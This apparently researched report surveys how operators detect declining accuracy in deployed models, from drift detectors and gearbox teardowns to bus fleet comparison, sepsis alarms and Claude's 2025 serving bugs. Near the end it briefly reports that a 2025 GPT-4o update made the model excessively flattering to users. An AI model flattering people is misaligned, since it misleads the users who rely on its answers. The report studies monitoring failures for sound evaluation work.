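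The second experiment tested the effect of time. A larger machine milled 392 pockets in steel in summer 2020 and 196 more in winter 2022, with the same design and settings. Eight models predicted whether one round feature of each pocket would be within tolerance. Their average accuracy fell from 94% to 52%, worse than calling every pocket good, which would have been right 79% of the time. The decline would not have been obvious to the machine's operator. Jourdan attributes it to wear, ageing and the change of season.

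Several detectors found this drift almost perfectly. Maximum mean discrepancy, which tests all ten features together, scored 0.97 to 0.99 depending on the significance level. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction scored only 0.18 to 0.70. These scores are a poor guide to false alerts in service, because Jourdan had to shuffle the data, which removed the correlation in time that had ruined the ordinary tests in the first experiment. The experiment also had no harmless change for comparison, so a detector that reacted to any difference between summer and winter would have scored just as well.

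Choosing the significance level is also hard, because there is no data from drifts that have not happened yet. Jourdan suggests starting at 5% and lowering the level if false alerts are frequent. This is practical, but it responds only to errors that people notice. Lowering the level also makes the detector more likely to miss real changes, which go unreported because they trigger no alert.

### Using alerts to decide when to retrain

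A detector can also reduce the number of labels needed by showing when to retrain a model. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this on cloud data in two studies. In *McUDI*, the 2024 replay of disk and job failures, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test only on features of above-average importance to the model, about seven of 19 for disks and nine of 15 for jobs. They retrained the model after an alert and collected labels only for the batches that had caused one.

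McUDI saved few labels. It retrained the disk model in 23.4 of 25 periods on average and used about 3.75 million labels instead of 4.01 million, or 6.5% fewer. For the job model, it saved about 30,000 of 334,000 labels, or 9%. Accuracy stayed close to that of a model retrained every period, which is unsurprising because McUDI retrained almost as often.

McUDI's alerts were hardly better than chance. On disks, it raised an alert for 69% of the batches in which the model's error had risen significantly, but also for 56% of the others. On jobs, the figures were 82% and 99%, so an alert was more likely when the error had not risen significantly. The detector mostly responded to changes in the data rather than to lost accuracy.

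*Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) added two months of job records from an Alibaba computing cluster. It compared three versions of the test, which used all features, only the important ones, or a smaller set of combined features from principal component analysis. The table gives each model's average AUROC. The brackets show the number of labels each strategy used as a share of the number used when retraining every period.

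| Data | Never retrained | Retrained every period | Alerts from all features | Alerts from important features | Alerts from combined features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze disks | 92% | 96% (100%) | 96% (100%) | 95% (72%) | 96% (95%) |
| Google jobs | 77% | 83% (100%) | 83% (87%) | 81% (84%) | 83% (89%) |
| Alibaba jobs | 58% | 62% (100%) | 58% (0%) | 61% (35%) | 60% (20%) |

The Alibaba result looks best, with three-quarters of the benefit from about a third of the labels. But the study lacks a comparison with retraining every third period. The first few updates may bring most of the benefit whenever they happen, in which case a fixed schedule would work as well as a detector. Even the best Alibaba model was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

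No version of the test was best on all three datasets, and a good result in one trial did not guarantee a good result in another. On the Alibaba data, the test on all features found 66% of the drifts when the researchers checked it on pairs of consecutive periods, but it never raised an alert when they used it to trigger retraining. They recommend a trial period in which operators compare detectors against no retraining and constant retraining.

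They also tested the common advice to count how many features have changed. The count did not separate periods when the model's error rose from periods when it didn't, and some harmful periods had fewer changed features than harmless ones. Individual features were sometimes more informative. Six of the 12 Alibaba features changed only in harmful periods, but the data contained just one harmless period, so this could easily be a coincidence.

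Collecting labels only after an alert saves labels, but it leaves operators with none from periods without alerts, so they can't tell whether the detector missed a decline. To measure missed declines, they would need to label at least some cases from those periods too.

### Asking for a few labels

CDSeer, which Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Time to Retrain?*, asks for a small, steady supply of labels. The team included engineers from the telecommunications company Ericsson. CDSeer trains a second model, the inspector, and watches how often it disagrees with the model in service:

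1. Group the latest 1,000 data points into clusters of similar points.
2. Ask an expert to label one point from each cluster, at most 1% of the data.
3. Store the newest labels, 15 by default, and spread them to similar unlabelled points.
4. Retrain the inspector on the result.
5. Apply a Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, to the disagreements between the two models, and raise an alert if they become more frequent.

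The expert can swap a point for an easier one from the same cluster. The inspector learns from recent labels, so it can detect a new relation between inputs and outcomes even when the inputs look the same.

Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer on a month of data from Ericsson routers at hundreds of sites, where a model predicted network congestion in the next hour. Equipment upgrades had twice changed what the readings for delay and stability meant, but according to the researchers, the inputs had not drifted. They compared CDSeer with a Page–Hinkley test that was given every label, and with ECHO, an older method that chooses its own points to label.

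| Detector | Precision of alerts | Drifts found | Data labelled | Accuracy of the router model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 96.6% |
| Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% | 97.9% |
| ECHO | 14% | 100% | 48% | 94.6% |
| CDSeer | 71% | 100% | 0.6% | 96.8% |

CDSeer found both drifts with about 280 labels and averaged slightly less than one false alert per run. It made 80 requests for labels, while ECHO made 22,459. Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that an alert tracked a real change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The practical benefit is less clear, because the model's accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Congestion made up less than 4.1% of the cases, so a model that never predicted it would have been almost 96% accurate. Recall before and after each alert would have been more informative than accuracy.

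Jourdan accepts that label-free detectors can't detect drift that changes outcomes without changing inputs, but calls it "rather exotic" and reports none in the three Darmstadt cases. In Ericsson's router data, it happened twice in a month. Two upgrades at one company don't establish how common such drift is in gearboxes or bearings, but maintenance crews also install redesigned parts, so operators shouldn't rule it out.

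CDSeer did much worse on Google's job failures. With 0.8% of the data labelled, it found 36% of the drifts, and only 18% of its alerts were correct. The true dates of these drifts are unknown, so Pham and colleagues judged CDSeer against the alerts of a Page–Hinkley test that used fully labelled data. Some of CDSeer's apparent errors may therefore be errors by the Page–Hinkley test.

Labels for routers are easy to get because operators know an hour later whether there was congestion. A label for a gearbox may require a teardown inspection, so labelling 0.6% of 1,000 gearboxes could mean six teardowns. If 2% of the fleet is close to failure, six gearboxes chosen at random would miss all of them 89% of the time. Choosing the six from different clusters should help if failing gearboxes give unusual readings, but not if a new kind of failure gives normal ones.

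Combining the two kinds of detector might cost less. Bayram and colleagues describe hierarchical designs in which one layer gives a warning and a second confirms or rejects it. In maintenance, a test on the inputs could prompt a few inspections, which would show whether accuracy had fallen. Because the inspections would be concentrated where the data had changed, this design would still miss failures that look normal in the data, as a test on the inputs alone does.

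### When the drift is the fault

All of these detectors treat drift as a problem with the model. In *Machine Learning based Concept Drift Detection for Predictive Maintenance*, Zenisek, Holzinger and Affenzeller (2019) instead treated it as a possible sign of a defect in the machine. They tested a drift detector on synthetic data and then on industrial radial fans. *Enhancing cooling tower performance with condition monitoring and machine learning* applies the idea to a cooling tower. A neural network learns how the healthy tower behaves, and a growing error in its estimates suggests that the tower has changed.

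This approach needs almost no labels, only a period when the machine was known to be healthy. Zenisek and colleagues call their fan results promising. But an alert from such a system does not measure a failure predictor's accuracy, and it could mean either a worn fan blade or a moved sensor.

Jourdan proposes handling this ambiguity according to how long a fault lasts. If a fault is brief, such as one badly milled part, a lasting change in the data probably means drift, and engineers can use a label-free detector to look for it. If a fault is permanent, the data alone can't distinguish it from drift, so engineers should update the model on a schedule or after known events.

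The third Darmstadt case follows this rule. A chemical company sifts pigment through vibrating meshes that sometimes tear and let coarse particles into the product. Workers check the mesh through a window every two hours, but dust often hides the tears. Jourdan put accelerometers on a test machine and cut the mesh during each of four runs. The vibration changed visibly after each cut. But it also differed between runs, because workers had fitted a new mesh each time, so a model from one run would not work on the next.

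The system therefore has no drift detector. At the start of each production run, it records two hours of data and trains a new model of normal vibration. The best model in the test runs had an average AUROC of 91%. The company installed the system on two machines in late 2023, and it detected both tears that occurred there before the dissertation appeared in 2024. Staff confirmed this only afterwards. Jourdan does not report how many false alarms the system gave. If the mesh tore during the first two hours, the new model would treat a torn mesh as normal, so a visual check matters most at the start of a run.

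### Estimating accuracy instead of detecting change

Since harmless changes cause so many alerts, some researchers try to estimate the model's current accuracy directly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the main technique, importance weighting. Engineers take old cases with known outcomes and give each one a weight

w(x) = P_live(x) / P_ref(x)

so that types of reading that have become more common count for more. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of readings under light load and 6% under heavy load. If heavy loads rise from 10% to 60% of readings, each old heavy-load case gets a weight of 6 and each light-load case a weight of 0.44. The estimated error rate rises from 1.5% to 4%. A detector would have said only that the loads had changed.

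The estimate needs no new labels, but it is noisier than the number of labelled cases suggests. If the engineers start with 1,000 labelled cases, the weighted set is only about as precise as 265 equally weighted ones, because most of the weight falls on 100 of them. The estimate also assumes that each load is as dangerous as before. According to the 2026 paper, research has mostly relied on such strong assumptions about where a change originates. The paper addresses the case where the population and the quality of the data change together. A maintenance fleet that adds heavier work and new sensors in the same year would be an example.

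Other methods estimate a model's performance from its own confidence. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that neural networks tend to be overconfident, often more so when some classes are rare. If engineers apply one correction to all predictions, the 980 healthy gearboxes will largely determine it, and it may be wrong for the 20 that are failing. Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately, which also lets it estimate measures other than overall accuracy. They report better estimates than earlier methods under a range of shifts. With 20 failures a year, however, the correction for failing gearboxes would be based on very few examples.

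*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that a shift can amplify a model's biases, so its own outputs are a poor guide to its accuracy. Its method blends the model's outputs with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and measures how closely the original model agrees with the blend. This resembles CDSeer's inspector but doesn't need fresh labels. The method improved on earlier estimates across several datasets. Using it on a gearbox would require an outside model that can interpret vibration data, and both models could be wrong together if a redesigned bearing fails in a new way.

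*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many past cases in which researchers measured both the size of a shift and the model's true accuracy. The evaluator then predicts accuracy under a new shift. Few maintenance operators have such a collection of cases. A fleet that has been through two sensor changes and one redesign has three, and perhaps no reliable accuracy figure for any of them.

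Errors in estimating a model's error rate matter most where failures are rare. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the steadier of two methods usually estimated a radar detector's error rate to within ten percentage points. That could reveal a collapse like the one in the Darmstadt milling data, where accuracy fell by 42 points. In the gearbox fleet, however, quadrupling the number of breakdowns changes the error rate by only 0.6 points, which is well within that margin.

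### Better detectors do not always give better models

Most tests of detectors use artificial drift, because researchers then know exactly when it began. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) added simulated drifts to seven real datasets. Label-free detectors did better when the researchers altered the features than when they altered the labels, as theory predicts. Most detectors did worse when drift was gradual. The researchers had first shuffled the data to remove any existing drift, but this also removed the correlation over time, so the benchmark can't show how many false alerts a detector would give on slowly changing machine readings.

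*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) calls the evaluation of drift detectors poorly standardised. One problem is how correct alerts are counted. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) counts an alert as correct if it comes within 100 samples of the drift. A network router may produce 100 samples in a few seconds, but a fleet of 1,000 gearboxes could take more than a month to produce 100 outcomes.

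The same study tested ADWIN, two other detectors and an ideal detector that always raised the alert at the right time, using synthetic data with abrupt drifts. Detection clearly improved the model on one dataset, but on another, models that responded to correct alerts made more errors than models that kept learning without a detector. Large numbers of false alerts made the models worse in nearly all cases. One plausible reason is that a model that starts afresh after an alert loses what it had learned and has few new examples to replace it. In maintenance, where new failures arrive slowly, that loss could last for years.

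## Field evidence on inspections, fleet comparison and retraining

A drift detector can give an operator reason to doubt a model, but it cannot prove the model wrong. To find or limit a model's errors, operators can also disassemble and inspect removed parts, compare vehicles with one another, run a new model alongside the existing alarms, or retrain the model. Engineers have tried the first three on machines in normal service, but most tests of retraining are replays of old records.

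### Taking removed parts apart

Teardown inspections showed the US Army that one of its trusted gear indicators hardly worked. The indicator, FM4, ran on both Apache and Black Hawk helicopters. To calculate it, software removes the vibration that a healthy gear would produce and measures how spiky the remaining signal, d, is:

FM4 = mean[(d − d̄)⁴] / (mean[(d − d̄)²])²

Here d̄ is the average of d. Noise that follows a bell curve scores 3, and the usual alarm threshold is between 5 and 7. A single damaged tooth adds a sharp knock once per turn, which raises the score. As damage spreads around the gear, the energy of the whole signal rises, which increases the denominator, and the score can fall.

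The indicator FM4 had given good results on test stands where researchers damaged a single tooth. *Evaluation of Gear Condition Indicator Performance on Rotorcraft Fleet* (Antolick, Branning and colleagues, 2010) compared FM4 with other indicators on stored data from 12 Apache nose gearboxes. Teardowns had confirmed gear damage in all 12, mostly pitting, flaking and heavy wear. For each indicator, the table leaves out gearboxes with too little data.

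| Indicator | Damaged gearboxes flagged |
|---|---|
| FM4, standard version | 2 of 11 |
| FM4, version with the fewest false alarms | 0 of 11 |
| NA4, a successor to FM4 | 7 of 11 |
| DA1, overall vibration energy | 8 of 11 |
| Sideband Level Factor | 5 of 12 |
| Sideband Index | 11 of 12 |

FM4 also raised many false alarms. The researchers listed 96 confirmed cases on eight helicopters. Teardowns of some flagged gearboxes had revealed unusual contact patterns between the gear teeth, which engineers judged harmless. One version of FM4 repeated only 66 of the 96 false alarms, but it missed every damaged gearbox. An operator who tuned FM4 only by counting false alarms would have chosen that version.

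The Sideband Index measures vibration at the two frequencies on either side of the one at which the gear teeth mesh. Its score of 11 out of 12 probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers chose it for having responded to these same gearboxes. They don't report how many false alarms it gave. An indicator with one miss would need to be tested on 38 damaged gearboxes to meet the Army's own standard of 90% confidence in 90% accuracy. The sample may also favour vibration indicators in general, since the paper describes the cases as faults that gear indicators had flagged. A gearbox whose damage left no trace in the vibration might never have been taken apart for inspection.

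Inspecting parts removed for other reasons can reduce this bias. Slides published by the PHM Society (2009) show that the Army also sent in parts that mechanics had removed during scheduled work, or after oil analysis or a visual check. If inspectors find damage in one of these parts and its vibration data were normal, the monitoring missed a fault.

A single success is less informative because it doesn't show whether the monitoring missed other faults. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, analysts spotted signs of a faulty bearing in data from one Apache helicopter, the Army grounded it, and inspectors confirmed that a tail rotor bearing was badly degraded.

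Each teardown takes a part out of service and takes up laboratory time. Often the part turns out to have nothing wrong with it, as with seven of the eight hanger bearings the Army examined. Teardowns are easiest to justify for parts whose failure could kill people.

### Comparing each vehicle with its peers

A bus operator is unlikely to pay for laboratory teardowns. A cheaper check is whether one bus behaves differently from others that do the same work in the same weather. Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets*, tried this on 19 city buses in western Sweden from 2011 to 2015. The team came from Halmstad University and the manufacturer, Volvo. For a signal such as the coolant gauge, the method works as follows:

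1. Summarise each bus's readings for the day as a histogram.
2. Find the most typical histogram in the fleet.
3. Give each bus a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the fleet that lies further from the typical histogram.
4. Average each bus's scores over 30 days and flag a bus if its average is too low to be chance.

If the buses are interchangeable, the daily scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 30-day average is then about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12 × 30), or 0.053. The researchers' threshold for the coolant gauge corresponds to a chance of about one in 1,000 that an interchangeable bus would average that low, so they flagged a bus when its average fell below roughly 0.34. A bus that suddenly became the odd one out every day would reach that level in about 11 days. That is fast enough to catch a wasteful cooling fan, but too slow for a helicopter shaft that breaks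 within hours of the first warning.

The method's best finding was a fault nobody had thought to look for. One bus had an unusually cool engine from the first month. Neither the operator nor Volvo's engineers could explain the low temperature, and they suspected a bug in the data collection until the difference vanished after a repair. Liquid had leaked into an electronic control unit and left the cooling fan running at full speed, which uses 5 to 6% of the engine's power. The same fan problem later turned up on three other buses.

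Over the four years, 16 of the 19 buses deviated on the coolant gauge. Maintenance records explained at least five of these with certainty, including the four with fan faults. Many other deviations ended around the time of a plausible repair, but the timing could be coincidental because each bus visited a workshop about 11 times a year. At that rate, a deviation that ended on a random date would have at least a one-in-three chance of ending within a week of a visit.

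Some deviations came from repairs, because a bus that spent weeks in a heated workshop in winter looked abnormal beside buses on the road. The threshold flagged 10% of the data by design, about 90 times more than chance would produce among interchangeable buses. The flags therefore reflect a mix of faults, workshop stays and lasting differences in how drivers used the buses.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues tested their peer-comparison method against one that learns each bus's normal behaviour during an initial period and keeps that baseline fixed. They set both to flag the same share of the data. The fixed-baseline method treated cold weather as a change in the bus, so it produced similar curves for different buses, with peaks in winter. Peer comparison avoided this, and its alerts matched temperature-related repairs better. The researchers could not quantify the advantage because interpreting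 the repair records took too much subjective judgement.

Comparing a bus with the rest of its fleet can also show that a repair hasn't fixed the problem. On one bus, exhaust temperature and engine pressure were unlike the rest of the fleet's from the start. A workshop repaired a leaking air cooler, but the difference remained. Two months later a cylinder jammed, and the bus was out of service for about 30 days. Checking the data again after the repair might have prompted mechanics to look for another cause.

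Results for air compressors were worse, and the researchers call the method's overall accuracy "quite poor". However, Fan, Nowaczyk and Rögnvaldsson's *Evaluation of Self-Organized Approach for Predicting Compressor Faults* (2015), an earlier study of the same buses, reported that the method detected several roadside failures well in advance. Some buses began to deviate from the fleet just after mechanics fitted a new compressor, possibly because it was stronger than the fleet's worn ones.

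This points to the method's main weakness. Suppose each bus's temperature is its own value a plus an effect s that all buses share. The comparison then uses

(a + s) − median(a + s) = a − median(a)

and s disappears. This is helpful when s is winter. It is harmful when s is a bad batch of thermostats, a faulty software update or ten years of wear. If a faulty part reaches 12 of the 19 buses, the seven healthy ones become the outliers. The Swedish fleet was especially exposed to shared ageing, since 14 of the buses dated from the same year. An operator can reduce the risk by also tracking the fleet's median against the same season in earlier years, which would bring s back into view.

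### A learned model beside the existing alarms

A new anomaly detection system may have missed a shared fault in this way during a trial on Super Puma helicopters. After a change of grease, tail rotor bearings on several aircraft were damaged. The existing vibration monitor raised alerts on one of these aircraft, and inspectors found three damaged bearings. The new system raised no alerts. One suspected reason is that its training data already included readings affected by the problem, so the damage looked normal.

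The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the trial. GE Aviation built the system and Bristow Helicopters used it on its AS332L fleet, which had 15 helicopters when the research began. The authority had commissioned the work partly because of a gearbox removed in 2002 with a large crack in a gear. The vibration monitor had given no alert, and mechanics found the crack only because a secondary crack happened to shed a chip of metal. In a replay of the recorded data, the new system would have flagged the gearbox about 40 flight hours before it was removed.

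GE could not assemble a clean set of training data, because old records included data from unknown faults and broken sensors. Its software therefore modelled the data as a mixture of overlapping clusters and removed clusters that did not represent gearboxes in general. Engineers set how much to remove, normally 1 or 2%, but they chose 8% here because sensor faults were so common. The UK Civil Aviation Authority paper warns that the model will still learn bad data as normal if there is enough of it.

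Maintenance posed another problem because it often caused a sudden step in the readings. Most components had two kinds of model. A trend model compared each reading with the median of that component's own history, and an absolute model compared it with the fleet. After legitimate maintenance, an engineer could manually reset the trend model. The absolute model kept its reference, so it could still raise an alert if the repair had left the component abnormal. During the second trial, GE's analysts read Bristow's maintenance records to decide when to reset. Antolick and colleagues rejected NA4 partly because it relies on past readings and the Army's onboard systems cannot detect when mechanics have replaced a gearbox.

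The existing alarms on Super Pumas handled maintenance less safely. Aerossurance's *Super Puma Epicyclic Gear Health Monitoring Background* quotes Norwegian investigators as saying that the later models typically learn their thresholds from the first 25 flight hours after someone fits a part or works nearby. If the part is already faulty, the threshold starts too high. On Bristow's helicopters, engineers also normally had the system relearn the baseline after they investigated an alert, so the new baseline could include a persistent fault.

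Broken instruments were among the faults the new system detected most often. Twice, simultaneous alerts on several components pointed to a faulty data acquisition unit. Engineers moved the unit to another helicopter, and the alerts moved with it. This swap is an easy way to distinguish a sensor fault from a mechanical one without taking anything apart.

GE and Bristow published 15 illustrative cases from the 2006 trial and 15 from 2007 and 2008. One case in each period appears in two rows of the table.

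| Outcome | 2006 | 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new system detected a fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems detected it | 4 | 9 |
| Only the existing system detected it | 1 | 0 |
| New system gave a false or premature alert | 2 | 1 |
| Existing system gave a possible false or premature alert | 1 | 1 |
| Cause unknown | 2 | 4 |

Five of the six faults that only the new system detected in 2006 were instrument faults, and the sixth was a possible gearbox fault. In 2007 and 2008, the new system often gave earlier or clearer alerts when both systems detected a fault. But these are selected cases from about 3,000 alerts, so they can't be used to estimate the new system's recall or precision.

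The definition of a correct alert was also generous. An alert counted as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings then returned to normal, so replacing a healthy gearbox that had an unusual vibration pattern would qualify. Bristow asked Eurocopter for teardown reports on removed gearboxes and received none during either trial, although one of those removals came only in the final month. The paper says this lack of feedback seriously hinders the development of vibration monitoring.

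Running both systems together roughly doubled the number of alerts to review. Each system produced about one alert for every seven flight hours, counting the existing system's alerts before any filtering. In the second trial, a stricter threshold would have cut the new system's alerts from 1,509 to 587 while still flagging 14 of the 15 published cases. GE also did the daily review in that trial to spare Bristow's engineers. An operator would normally have to buy that service or staff it.

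The existing alarms, in turn, caught the tail rotor damage that the new model missed. GE then built a simpler model from just two shaft indicators, and it gave clear alerts on the same data. Without the older system, the new model's gap might have gone unnoticed. Parallel running also makes evaluation easier if crews don't act on the new model's alerts, because acting on an alert can hide what would have happened otherwise. Bristow acted on some of them, so its trial had only part of this benefit.

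The paper recommended extending such systems to the UK's offshore helicopter fleets, with controls on how engineers build and update the models. It also recommended a "Controlled Service Introduction" to validate their performance. The new system took its inputs from the existing monitor without altering it, so an operator could keep the old alarms. The UK Civil Aviation Authority still lists the paper as current.

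Two models that use the same sensors will both miss faults that those sensors don't pick up. GE's method detected no anomalies in the data from G-REDL, a helicopter whose planet gear broke in 2009. A different kind of sensor can add more protection than a better model. In tests after that accident, the gearbox's magnetic chip detectors caught 12% of the loose metal particles, while a monitor in the oil flow registered 38.6%, according to Aerossurance. In 2017, a manufacturer's bulletin required the EC225 to have a magnetic plug that samples the full oil flow.

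### Retraining on a schedule, on an alert, or not at all

In the Delft group's replays of data-centre records, regular retraining usually helped a little, and retraining only after a drift alert often saved little work. In the 2024 replay of Google jobs, the detector that monitored only important features triggered an average of 12.5 of 14 possible retrainings. A plain test on all features triggered an average of 11.9, and both gave an AUROC of 86%.

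Fewer updates would be valuable because updates take staff time as well as computing time. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues point out that staff must check an updated model for compliance and make sure it works with the surrounding software. Engineers must also choose which data to keep. Hurtado and colleagues warn that retraining on all old and new data becomes infeasible as records grow, while training a neural network only on new data can make it lose what it learned from the old. A model used for a maintenance fleet might then fail to recognize a rare fault that last occurred five years ago.

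Dreyfus and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Engineers identify the kinds of drift they expect, then select the sampling and updating scheme that minimises cost within the plant's constraints. This is more sensible than copying another company's monthly schedule, but it depends on identifying the drift correctly, which they say needs further research. Retraining after known events, such as a sensor change, is easier. A fixed schedule may leave a model out of date for months after such a change, much as the F-35's false-alarm filters lagged behind its software updates.

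Changing the retraining schedule doesn't fix bad labels. If records list parts replaced after an alarm as healthy, retraining more often only degrades the model sooner. Such records arise easily. On the Swedish buses, mechanics replaced many compressors as a precaution, without a reliable way to measure their condition. Some repairs also entered the database months late, so a failure could be wrongly included in or left out of a training window.

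Tearing down a random sample of replaced parts provides labels for estimating precision and retraining. Suppose crews replace 100 flagged gearboxes in a year and inspect 20 chosen at random. If 14 are damaged, the estimated precision is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Engineers can then retrain on the 20 inspected gearboxes, counting each five times to represent all 100, and leave out the 80 whose condition is unknown. The labels are still imperfect because a teardown shows damage but not how long the part would have lasted.

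An updated model should also be tested before it replaces the old one. When GE rebuilt its helicopter models between the two trials, it excluded data from gearboxes with known faults and gave every remaining gearbox equal weight, so that one aircraft with a broken sensor could not dominate. It then ran the earlier cases through the new models. The cracked gear from 2002 stood out more clearly, and all six faults that only the new system had detected in 2006 still looked abnormal. The alert rate fell by about 10% in the second trial, although the helicopters had different problems that year. A library of confirmed faults makes this check quick to repeat, and teardowns are the best way to build one.

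### Which arrangements have the best evidence

The ranking below is based on how directly the evidence relates to errors in service, so an operator's best first step may be different. For example, a bus company could reasonably start with fleet comparison because it needs no labels and little new equipment.

| Rank | Arrangement | Strength of the evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
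| 1 | Teardown inspection | Checked indicators against the parts themselves and exposed both misses and false alarms | US Army programmes; the count of misses covers one type of gearbox |
| 2 | Learned model beside existing alarms | About 21,000 flight hours in service, but no teardown reports | One operator and one helicopter type; the developer prepared the report |
| 3 | Fleet comparison | Four years in normal service, with at least five deviations on the main signal firmly explained | 19 buses at one site; the method's own developers |
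| 4 | Retraining on a fixed schedule | Measured gains, mostly in replays that assume complete and prompt labels | For failure prediction, mainly one Delft group using public logs |
| 5 | Retraining on a drift alert | Similar replays, with small or inconsistent savings | The same Delft group |

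## Evidence from clinical models and AI services: what carries over

A hospital alarm works much like a helicopter's vibration monitor. Software turns a patient's measurements into a risk score, and a high score prompts someone to act before anyone knows the outcome. Chatbots and AI agents have less in common with machinery, but their providers also need to know whether a system still works as well as it did at release.

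### A sepsis alarm in US hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics can prevent deaths. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered US hospitals a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on data from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 76 to 83%.

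*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 63%. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them, a precision of 12%. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so recall was 33%. In 183 of the 843 stays, the patient had not received antibiotics promptly. An alert could have helped these patients most, and they accounted for about one in 38 of the stays with alerts.

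The gap between 63% and Epic's figures does not show that the model had got worse, because the two results came from different hospitals and used different definitions of sepsis. The problem is closer to unmeasured performance, since hospitals had adopted the model with little independent evidence about it. Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning hospitals should do before they switch the model on. That may be fair, but a hospital has to measure the model's performance locally to know whether the tuning worked.

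The Covid-19 pandemic later caused an abrupt distribution shift for the same model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the hospitals' first Covid cases. Alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so the rate per patient more than doubled. Michigan switched its alerts off. The increase was easy to notice, but it is less clear that precision fell, since Covid made many patients seriously ill and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

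In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. This should reduce the mismatch between hospitals. But each hospital must then produce good labels, which is hard when doctors' actions affect both the inputs and the outcomes.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much doctors' actions can inflate a model's measured performance. They tested the original model on about 77,000 Michigan stays. Its AUROC was 87% using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met sepsis criteria, and 53% using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from the doctors,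 just as a disk-failure model can get credit for predicting which disks technicians will remove.

Effective treatment can also make a model look less precise than it is. Suppose 100 flagged patients receive early antibiotics, 40 of them would otherwise have developed sepsis, and the treatment prevents it in 15. The records show 25 cases, so precision appears to be 25% when it was 40%. Hospitals lose less information this way than maintenance crews do, because treatment often fails to prevent the outcome. But doctors have no equivalent of a teardown to show whether a patient who stayed well would have become septic.

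### How Claude's answers got worse in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude complained of worse or inconsistent answers. At first this looked like normal variation, but engineers traced it to three separate faults in the systems that run the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose poorer responses too often.

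*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August. Another affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September. Engineers were still working out the extent of the problem a week later, when Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), added an older model to the list of those affected.

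Anthropic's technical account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), explains why detection took so long. The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none.

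An average can easily hide this. Suppose Claude answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. A user whose requests are misrouted then sees a drop of 20 percentage points, regardless of how many other requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of all requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 points, and engineers would need to ask about 490,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. If 16% are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 3.2 points, and they would need about 1,200 questions.

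Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations, and the faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic knew that complaints were rising but did not connect them to the change of 29 August. It responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that serve customers.

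This decline in service was real, and users noticed it, but the company's tests did not detect it. Its cause also differs from that of most of the maintenance cases, because the answers could get worse without any change in the users' questions or the trained model. The closest parallel is the case of the helicopter G-REDL, where a software update left some bearing indicators using data from an accelerometer that engineers had moved to another gearbox.

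Users do not always complain when a model gets worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery. The company gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the experts' impressions, which were the better evidence.

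### What the official guidance offers

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give the US government's fullest account of the problem. They wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report divides monitoring into six kinds:

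- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
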